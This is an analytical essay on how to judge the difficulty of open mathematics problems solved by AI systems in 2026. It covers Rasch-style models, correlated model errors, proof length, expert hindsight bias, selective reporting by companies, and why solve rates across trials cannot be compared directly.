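Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or companies may be improving many unrelated abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for open problems. If the abilities are unrelated, a high general score is weak evidence that a model can prove theorems in a field where its developer did little training.

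One general component accounted for about half the variation in scores in that analysis. A weaker second component was high for models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models that scored highest on it were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". This component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern with separate indices for the two fields. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

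These field indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software, because each one is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). They can show only that a model is unusually strong or weak in a field compared with other models.

Models' abilities also differ widely between fields of mathematics. In early 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that models were better than he was at proving inequalities, and probably more useful in optimization than in algebraic geometry or number theory. On algebraic geometry problems, they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two of reasoning. He attributed some of the difference to training data and to how much writing code helps in each field. These were impressions rather than measurements, and much stronger models have appeared since. But if the pattern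 persists, a geometry problem that models fail to solve may be no harder for people than a combinatorics problem that models solve easily.

Two models with the same total score can have different strengths. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug at a type of logic puzzle. Two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, had nearly equal scores on 250 questions about humorous changes to names, but one was more accurate by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other by about 35 when it was C.

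A preference for answer A on multiple-choice questions has nothing to do with ability, but the Rasch model would treat its effects as ability or difficulty. Proofs have no answer letters, but an AI system could have other habits that affect its results. If it usually tried to prove a conjecture before looking for a counterexample, false conjectures would look harder than they are.

Luo and colleagues used a model that allows for such differences. It gives each solver and each problem a position on a two-dimensional map and lowers the chance of success as the distance $d$ between them grows:

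$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \beta - d$$

The estimates then reflect both how hard a problem is in general and which solvers it suits. But a map needs far more data than a single scale does. Luo and colleagues had nearly 7.8 million results, while FME's benchmark run produced 340.

### Models that fail together

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline. More accurate models agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question on its test chose the same wrong option 87%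 of the time on average.

The five models in FME came from only two companies, so their shared zeros may partly reflect similar training. These zeros are therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than independent failures would be. The Rasch model assumes that results are independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account. If they are not, its estimates will look more precise than they are.

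Litt thinks mathematicians are much more diverse than AI models. He noted that models solved largely overlapping sets of benchmark problems, whereas each problem on those benchmarks had been solved by at least one person. He suggested thinking of a model as a single mathematician who is good at some problems and bad at others, but warned against reading too much into which problems those are, because there were only two or three strong models. A difficulty scale based on a few similar models could therefore mostly reflect their shared weaknesses.

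### A ranking for both people and AI

Combining results from people and AI does not produce a difficulty rating that holds for both. Suppose people solve one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while AI models solve the first 20% of the time and the second 80%. With equal numbers of people and AI models, the Rasch model would rate the two problems equally hard and predict a 50% success rate on each, which is wrong for both groups. With nine AI models for every person, it would rate the second problem as easier, which is true only for the AI models.

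Real disagreements are less extreme but still large. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 language models and compared it with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.34, similar to the highest figure that Li and colleagues found on exams. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the human ratings, but substituting the models' order for the human one would still be risky. Epoch AI likewise says that its index reflects how hard tasks are on average for AI, not for people.

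Separate difficulty scales for people and AI systems would be more informative. But no one has solved the open problems, so there are no human successes from which to estimate a human scale. Researchers would need to include problems that some people have solved but not published, like those in First Proof. If both people and AI systems tried these, the results would show how closely the two orders of difficulty agree on research mathematics.

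### What a usable trial would look like

The conditions that make costs comparable would also let us infer difficulty from which models solve which problems, provided that every model tried the same list. Repeated attempts matter because a single attempt can easily mislead. In 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight across both, so either run alone would have missed two that it could solve. The runs used different software, which may explain some of the difference.

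The most useful problems are ones a model solves about half the time, because the information from each attempt is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the solve rate. This is 25 times as large at a solve rate of 50% as at 1%. Twenty attempts at a 50% solve rate would estimate the odds of success to within a factor of about 2.4. At a 1% solve rate, the same precision would take about 500 attempts. For FME, even 20 attempts by each of five models on all 68 conjectures could cost about $2 million at $300 per attempt.

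It would therefore make sense to add easier problems before paying for hundreds of attempts on the hardest ones. The integer-sequence conjectures are good candidates because they also require Lean proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them. The list should also cover several fields, with easy and hard problems in each. Otherwise a model's weakness in geometry could make every geometry problem look hard.

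Finally, the trial would need several generations of models, which means keeping old models available and keeping linking problems out of the training data of new ones. Suppose a stronger model, D, joins the three in the invented example and solves problem Y 18 times out of 20 and problem Z 5 times out of 20. Its results on Y put its ability at about 3.3, and its results on Z then put Z's difficulty at about 4.4. The first three models' results gave only a lower limit for Z's difficulty. If D had been trained on published solutions to W, X and Y, its results on Z would show only that Z's difficulty is 1.1 above D's ability, and nobody could tell how far D is above the other models.

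## Can a finished proof show how hard the problem was?

Once a problem is solved, readers can see which ideas and earlier theorems the proof used. A problem's age and prize, forecasts, and solve rates leave this information out. The simplest way to use it is to measure the proof's length, which takes no expert judgment.

### The length of a proof

In a formal system such as Lean, a proof is a finite text that a program can check, so every provable statement has a shortest proof. Its length depends on the system and on the library of theorems the proof can cite. The AI's 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, while *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete argument in a few pages for readers with some graduate training in number theory. If Lean's library contained the result, the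 proof would take one line, but the problem would have been just as hard to solve.

A statement's length gives no computable limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were a computable function $f$ such that every provable statement of $n$ symbols had a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. A program could then decide whether a given statement is provable by calculating $f(n)$, listing every text up to that length, and checking whether any of them proves the statement. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, even in first-order logic, so no such function exists. For example, there is a provable statement whose shortest proof is longer than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, where $n$ is the length of the statement.

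A short proof can be very hard to find. If each step of a proof could be any of 100 moves, there would be $10^{20}$ possible ten-step proofs, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. In his 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length. A long proof can be easy if every step is routine. For example, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes only routine steps but fills many pages.

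The Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548 in FME, is a good example of a short proof that people missed. It dates from 1962 and says that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points, where $n$ is at least $k$. A tree is a connected graph without loops. GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the ways to put the points in order and then pick a later point that shares an edge with the first. If the graph has $m$ edges, there are $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this. An induction shows that there can be at most $(k-2)\,n!$ if some tree with $k$ points is missing, so in that case

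$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\text{and therefore}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant, but the model found it in only one of three attempts. The model also solved problem 571 in one of three attempts, and Bloom considers that proof the most difficult of the model's five.

Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that well-known conjectures with very short proofs are rare, which he took as mild evidence that mathematicians do not overlook many easy solutions. But this argument can't account for short proofs that nobody has found yet. After the unit distance result, Litt wrote that he suspected quite a few more were about to appear.

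*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (Zenil, 2012) measured how proof lengths are distributed for very small formulas. Zenil combined 607 sets of axioms with 161 formulas and gave all 97,727 combinations to Waldmeister, an automatic theorem prover. Waldmeister proved or disproved 91% of them in one step and 99% within nine steps, and the longest proof took 17. Zenil suggests that someone running a prover could use such figures to decide when to give up, because a proof becomes less likely as time passes. His counts don't fully support this, because Waldmeister settled 27% of the still unsettled formulas at the second step but 64% at the ninth.

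The proofs Waldmeister found may not be the shortest, and their lengths depend on the prover and the formulas. Waldmeister's proofs averaged 1.4 steps, while a different prover, working on 1,000 random statements of another kind, found proofs for only 12%, averaging 13 steps. Zenil warns against extrapolating from small systems. His distribution can't be used to estimate the length of an open problem's proof, because mathematicians don't choose their questions at random, and a question that takes one step to answer never becomes an open problem.

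### Counting hints

A better measure would leave out the steps that any specialist could fill in. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France, describes such a measure in his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues. He proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could also find a short hint by trying every possibility, so he suggests a score of roughly

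$$2^k + t$$

where $k$ is the length of the hints in bits and $t$ is the time the expert then needs. Suppose an expert would need a million hours alone but only 100 hours after a ten-bit hint. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit hints, so the score is 1,124, far below a million.

Gowers applied the idea to the unit distance conjecture. His first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint would be worth one bit if experts thought a proof and a disproof equally likely, but most believed the conjecture, so the hint is worth more. If they gave a disproof a 3% chance, the hint would be worth $\log_2(1/0.03)$, or about five bits. Further hints would point the expert toward generalizing Erdős's original construction and toward a particular sequence of number systems. Gowers guesses that the total length of the hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related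 problem on distinct distances would have needed many more hints because it involved several surprising ideas.

Nobody has written the book of standard hints that the measure would need, and Gowers calls his own estimates wild speculation. The score also depends on which experts receive the hints, because a number theorist and a geometer would need different hints for the same proof.

### Judging a problem after its solution

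Without such a measure, people have to read the proof and form an opinion. Litt suggests doing this despite the risk of changing the standard after the fact. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom expects that some problems in FM:OP may need their difficulty "adjusted with hindsight" if their solutions turn out simpler than expected.

Such adjustments are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. A finished proof shows the path that worked but usually leaves out the many others that looked just as promising when the solver had to choose.

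Experts should still lower some difficulty ratings after problems are solved. Suppose they rate 100 open problems as hard, but 20 of them have easy solutions that everyone overlooked. An AI system solves 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 80, or 18 easy problems and four hard ones. The experts should therefore lower their ratings for 18 of the 22 solved problems. But if hindsight bias leads them to lower all 22, they will conclude that the system has solved no hard problems. They will have reclassified the four solutions that were the best evidence of progress as easy, while leaving their ratings for the 78 unsolved problems unchanged.

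Two mathematicians described how their views of the unit distance result changed. Bloom was very surprised at first, less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's construction. Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Gowers changed his mind before he had seen the argument, so its apparent simplicity can't have influenced him. Bloom last revised his view after he knew how the construction worked, so it is hard to say how much of that change was hindsight.

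### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős's own construction for getting many unit distances among $n$ points is a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1 + 64$ and $16 + 49$, so a grid point away from the edge has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by that factor turns these distances into unit distances. With better choices than 65, the total is at least about

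$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed value greater than 1. The OpenAI model disproved this. Alon and colleagues calculate that their version of the construction achieves an exponent of about $1 + 6.24 \times 10^{-38}$.

The grid points can be written as $a + bi$, the whole numbers of a number system of degree 2, which means that each number has two coordinates. Erdős kept this system fixed and used more and more primes to find useful distances. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used number systems of ever higher degree, in which each of those primes splits into more factors. Combining the factors gives very many numbers with absolute value 1, and two points that differ by such a number are one unit apart. The construction then projects the points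 from many dimensions to the plane. A 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees an endless sequence of suitable number systems.

Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, explains why someone on the right track might have given up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another number system and keep it fixed. Every choice gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice matters and no reason to try a sequence of systems.

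Bloom lists four things that a mathematician would have needed to do:

1. Spend significant time on the conjecture.
2. Seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős repeatedly said he believed it.
3. Believe that other number systems were worth a long exploration.
4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would finish the argument.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four, as the model did. Arul Shankar, another co-author, found that most of the model's recorded reasoning was a search for a counterexample.

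It is less clear whether the problem would have been hard for people who met these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood, also a co-author, believes that if experts like those who wrote the paper had looked for a counterexample together, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. His experience is only weak evidence against Wood's view, because his attempt was brief and the group she imagines would have had more expertise. But Wood already knew the answer when she formed her view, and nobody can now test that view.

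### Erdős problems 74 and 1

Problem 74 concerns graphs that are almost bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be colored with two colors so that no edge joins two points of the same color. Suppose that every $n$-point subgraph of an infinite graph can be made bipartite by deleting at most $f(n)$ edges, where $f$ grows without limit but very slowly. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked in 1982 whether such a graph could still need infinitely many colors. They suspected it could, however slowly $f$ grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that if $f$ grows slowly enough, three colors always suffice.

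Its proof is an elementary induction. A graph is bipartite, meaning two colors are enough to color it, unless it contains an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. The proof deletes a few edges at a time, removing longer and longer odd cycles until none are left. It then restores the edges in reverse order, only a few at each stage, so the coloring can be repaired with a third color as long as the proof carefully controls where that color appears.

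The proof uses no advanced theory, so people didn't miss it for lack of knowledge. They more likely expected the wrong answer. Anyone who shared the suspicion of Erdős and his colleagues would have tried to build a graph that does not exist. The model's success in all six attempts, two of which cost under $100, fits this explanation. The problem may also have been neglected, although *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, a page from Fan Chung's collection of Erdős problems, lists a $250 prize for it.

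FME counts this result as a disproof, but most of the work is proving a theorem about every graph of a certain kind. So Gowers's contrast between a lucky counterexample and a deep proof doesn't fit every disproof.

Problem 1 asks about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$. A construction Tom Bohman published in 1998 had brought the fraction down to 0.22002. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as close to zero as one likes for suitable large $n$. Its proof uses linear algebra to construct ever larger square matrices whose determinants approach zero, then builds the sets from them. Bloom later found a more natural description in terms of lattices, which are regular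 grids of points in many dimensions.

The evidence from small sets probably made the answer harder to find. Notik (2026), in *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums*, notes that exact values are known only for sets of up to ten numbers. From seven numbers to ten, the smallest possible fraction falls from 0.344 to 0.328, 0.314 and 0.302, and nobody could tell from these figures whether it would eventually reach zero. The smallest explicit example from the new method has 1,701 numbers, and its fraction of 0.217967 is only about 1% below Bohman's. No exhaustive search could reach sets of that size, so people needed a theoretical reason to expect such an example. The best proven lower limit, of order $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, had never ruled out such sets, but anyone who trusted the conjecture would have tried to raise that limit instead of looking for them.

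### New ideas and rare combinations

The unit distance result combined known ideas, but hardly anyone knew the techniques and also had a reason to apply them to this problem. Other problems may need an idea with no precursor. Bloom compares known mathematics to a spiky shape with gaps between the spikes. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had been good at filling the gaps, and that it was an open question whether it could push the boundary outward.

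The difference between combining known ideas in a rare way and coming up with a new one matters for measuring difficulty, because a model that has read most of the literature already has the known ideas. Reading widely should help much less when a proof needs an idea that does not exist yet.

The obstacle in Problem 74 seems to have been a shared assumption. The solution needed no unfamiliar theory and, apparently, no major new technique. heise online's *Creative solution* quotes Tao on a similar case, a 60-year-old Erdős problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. According to Tao, mathematicians had settled on a poor first step, translating the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI kept to discrete methods. Problem 1 is harder to classify. The linear algebra is standard, but the matrices may involve a new idea, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested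 the proofs.

Litt suggests settling such questions by waiting five years and counting the new results that use the same ideas. Zeev Dvir's short proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture would do very well on this test because its method became very influential. Two of the AI results show early signs of similar reuse. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, a week after the unit distance result, people adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. *A Negative Answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy Question* (2026) combines the construction from problem 1 with an expansion in base three to answer another of Erdős's questions about subset sums.

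Counting the later results that build on a proof mainly measures how useful its idea is, and a useful idea may have been easy to find. Famous results also attract more follow-up work, and the count could rise just because AI makes follow-up papers easier to write.

### Caveats written in advance

The caveats that Epoch AI published with the FM:OP pilot offer some protection against hindsight. The caveat about prior art is the most relevant to rare combinations. It applies if an existing result already contained most of the solution, but not if the solution adapts known results in new ways, because much mathematical research does that. It probably wouldn't apply to the unit distance counterexample, since no earlier result came close to settling the conjecture.

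The caveats do not include simplicity, so looking easy now would not make the short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture count for less. Litt likewise does not discount laborious proofs, because the ability to work through a long argument is valuable in a mathematician. He suggests asking whether the same proof would be exciting if a person had written it. Gowers would have recommended the paper on the unit distance result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation if a person had written it.

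The caveats help decide whether a solution should count as evidence of AI's ability, but they don't measure how difficult the problem was. Experts could still disagree about whether an earlier result had done "most of the work". Before anyone solves a problem, contributors could also write down which approaches have failed and what kind of idea they expect a solution to need. Later judgments would then be easier to check, because other experts could compare the finished proof with that prediction.

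## Are AI systems solving harder problems than before?

Someone who says that AI now solves harder problems could mean any of three things:

- The record has risen: the hardest problem AI has solved is harder than any it had solved before.
- The solve rate at a fixed difficulty has risen: newer systems solve more of the same problems than older ones did.
- The typical problem that AI solves is harder than it used to be.

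AI sets a new record for difficulty by solving a single problem that people can agree is harder than any it solved before, no matter how many other problems it fails to solve. Epoch AI describes the results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

To show that the solve rate has risen, researchers need every success and failure from two systems that tried the same problems with similar resources. They don't need to know how hard the problems are, because the difficulty is the same for both systems. Showing that the typical solved problem has become harder requires the most evidence. Researchers need a difficulty rating for every solved problem and some assurance that people haven't changed which problems they give to AI.

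The solve rate can rise while the typical solved problem gets easier. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. An older system solves 10 easy problems and 5 hard ones, and a newer system solves 60 easy and 10 hard. The newer system is better at both kinds, but hard problems make up only one in seven of its solutions, down from one in three for the older system. If people stop giving a system easy problems, the typical solved problem can also get harder with no change in the system's ability.

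### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as mid- or low-tier problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He expected AI to resolve some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning conjectures that someone had stated in print, that at least one person was really interested in, and that somebody had preferably spent a few hours on. By November, a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

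| 2026 | Solved by AI or with its help | Rating that existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | A few open problems | None (Litt compared them to contest problems afterwards) |
| March | The hypergraph problem | One to three months for the best-placed expert |
| May | The unit distance conjecture | A place on Bloom's list of top Erdős problems |
| August | Ten problems chosen by OpenAI | Fame, for some of them |
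| September | Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | A million-dollar prize, offered in 2000 |
| October | 372 problems, some only in part | Fame, for many of them |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis | A million-dollar prize, offered in 2000 |

The March problem is the only one in the table with an expert's estimate of working time. Bloom's list comes next closest to a difficulty rating. He published it on 16 April, 34 days before OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom included the conjecture because it was hard and had resisted intensive study. He also wanted to correct the impression from earlier AI announcements that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had tried.

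The most quoted difficulty rating for August is OpenAI's statement that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Outsiders learned of this rating at the same time as the solutions, and it is disputed for one problem, soficity, which asks whether every group can be approximated by permutations of finite sets. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Fournier-Facio thinks two earlier papers showed people had not reached a stalemate. Both descriptions could be accurate, because mathematicians can develop the ideas a solution needs without making progress on the main result.

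AI models also gave inconsistent answers when asked to rate the August problems. thezvi quotes one instance of Claude Fable 5 as writing that any single result could plausibly be the main basis of a case for a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, but adds that other instances gave less favorable assessments.

The September and November problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, are hard to rank by difficulty. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the same prize for each. OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes question had been open for roughly 90 years, while Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, dates the Riemann hypothesis to 1859. Between two individual problems, a difference of that size is weak evidence of which is harder.

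Mathematicians rated the October results mostly after seeing them. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that the proof that part of the critical strip contains no zeros of the zeta function would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a person had done it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalls thinking the same result was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list, and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later. Santens's and Wu's memories of what they believed before the release are less prone to hindsight bias than a judgment of the finished proof, but nobody had written these beliefs down in advance.

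The November proof involved a person throughout. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, first to an easier version of the problem and then to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed every step within a day. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, he and Buckmaster also released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

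### What the announcements leave out

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao observed that most evidence of this kind has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarize the four shortcomings he identified, which are reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination.

Companies announce successes but not failures, which creates reporting bias. The only public figure for the number of attempts behind the ten August results is a rumor, repeated on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems". That would be a success rate of about 2%.

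When a company doesn't disclose its costs, readers can't tell whether a new record came from a more capable system or from spending more on the same model. The September result took thousands of agents, while several models each solved the March problem in a single run.

The amount of human guidance also varied from step to step. In February, OpenAI's in-house models spent a week on the first round of First Proof, working alongside mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields. The Sociable, a technology news site, notes that the rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI. By contrast, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then involved close guidance again. The table above therefore mixes two different records,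 one of AI working alone and one of people working with AI.

Contamination means that earlier work contains some or all of a problem's solution. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an extreme case from October 2025. Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree, and at the mild end a model recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

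Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming: nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. If a system solves a problem in August, an older one might have solved it in March if anyone had tried. The dates in the table are therefore the latest possible dates at which AI became able to solve each problem, and part of the apparent rise could come from people trying famous problems later than obscure ones.

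### How volume raises the record

Trying more problems produces harder successes even if the system never improves. If a system has a chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, independently, the chance of at least one solution is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Take a set of problems so hard that the system has only a 0.1% chance with each.

| Problems tried | Chance of at least one solution | Expected number of solutions |
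|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 4 |

A company that tried a system on 50 of these problems would probably have no breakthrough to announce. If it tried the same system on 4,000, it would almost certainly have at least one, and probably several.

The Rasch model gives an idea of how far this can push the record. When a problem's difficulty $\beta$ is far above a system's ability $\theta$, the chance of success is close to $e^{\theta - \beta}$. Among $n$ problems of that difficulty, the expected number of solutions is $n\,e^{\theta - \beta}$, which equals one when

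$$\beta = \theta + \ln n$$

Going from 50 attempts to 4,000 raises this difficulty by $\ln 80$, or about 4.4. The hardest problem solved would then typically be one that the system was about 80 times less likely to solve than the previous hardest. This assumes that there are enough problems at each level of difficulty and that success on one is independent of success on the others. If every problem in a field requires an idea that the system never finds, a thousand attempts in that field would all fail.

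Litt accounted for the number of attempts in his forecast. He thought AI systems in early 2026 could already resolve some mildly interesting conjectures at "pass at 1 million", meaning at least one success in a million attempts.

Trying more problems probably doesn't explain most of the increase in solutions in 2026. Early in the year, Feng and colleagues ran a Gemini system on 700 conjectures from Bloom's website. By the latest count, it found four new solutions. OpenAI's list in October was 5.7 times as long. At the Gemini system's rate, a list of that length would have yielded about 23 new solutions, but OpenAI counts more than 230 problems as fully solved. This is only a rough check because the lists and the effort per problem differed. But the Gemini system mostly solved obscure questions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's list was easier.

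### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, so it reported some kind of result on 9.3% of them. Counting manuscripts instead of problems would almost double the apparent number of results.

Leech and colleagues break the results down. OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234, and another 27%, or about 100, as solved in special cases. That leaves about 37 with some other kind of progress. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results, or about 156. The share of the 4,000 problems that counts as a success therefore depends on the definition:

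| Definition of success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Errors in the manuscripts affect the rate much less than this choice does. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Even if all 17 concerned different problems and none could be fixed, the broadest rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.9%.

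OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for the problems with a result, but no average for the roughly 3,600 without one. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and infer that it took far more than three hours.

The release addressed some of Tao's concerns better than the August announcement did. OpenAI gave the total number of problems attempted and estimated the computing used per result. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, along with their prompts. In Proofs and Prompts' collection, however, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 problems partly addresses the second complaint, since it gives an overall failure rate. The complaint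 about selection is more serious for measuring progress, because a 9.3% rate on the 4,000 most important open problems would mean something quite different from the same rate on problems OpenAI had picked because they looked promising.

Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment while the model stays internal, because only OpenAI can give the same 4,000 problems to that model and an older one. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's mathematical advisers had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and that OpenAI defended continuing to do so.

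### Why the solve rates can't be ranked

Researchers have published both the successes and failures of several other trials. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements. It also proved 44 of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures that Adamczewski later used.

| System | Problems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | Erdős statements available in Lean | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
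| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | Integer-sequence conjectures | 44 of 492 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Erdős (FME) | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model | October list | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% |

These rates are misleading measures of capability because they don't account for how hard the problems are. OpenAI's internal model had about the same rate on its list as the earlier agent had on integer sequences, but the October results include a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, while nearly half of the integer-sequence entries list no references. The 2.5% and 2.9% rates for Erdős problems are just as misleading, because the 353 statements included variants and separate parts of the same problem, whereas Bloom had picked his 68 partly for their difficulty.

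The two Erdős lists probably overlap, which makes the contrast clearer. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 FME conjectures from the same public library that supplied the 353 problems on the other list. All 68 were still open in August, so the earlier agent must have failed on any it tried. None of its nine successes was an FME conjecture, though one settled a variant of a problem on the FME list.

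The solve rates are not comparable, mainly because the lists contain different mixes of easy and hard problems, and more data would not fix this. Suppose system P solves 50% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones, while system Q solves 60% and 5%. If half of P's list is easy, P solves about 26% of it. If only 5% of Q's list is easy, Q solves about 8%. Q is better at both kinds of problem but has less than a third of P's solve rate. Correcting for this requires knowing how many problems of each difficulty were on each list, and nobody has a difficulty scale that covers them all.

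The definitions of success differ as well. FME accepts only a full Lean proof or disproof produced for at most $300, while the October count includes special cases written up as ordinary papers. Leech and colleagues also contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, a comparison that, taken at face value, would mean OpenAI's systems had become five times worse.

### Two successes out of 68

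Models in the same trial face the same problems, so their solve rates can be compared directly. In FME, with one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none. This is weak evidence of progress, because two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate of 2 in 68 would still resolve none about 13% of the time.

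A paired test uses the fact that the models tried the same conjectures. Conjectures on which two models had the same result give no evidence about which is better, so only the others count. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed on two conjectures, both in GPT-6 Astra's favor. If the two models were equally good, each difference would be like the toss of a fair coin, and two tosses come up the same way half the time:

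$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

The benchmark scores alone therefore can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a model that solved nothing. With three conjectures, as in the score before Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the prices, $p$ would have been 0.25. If all the differences are in the same direction, at least six are needed to bring $p$ below 0.05.

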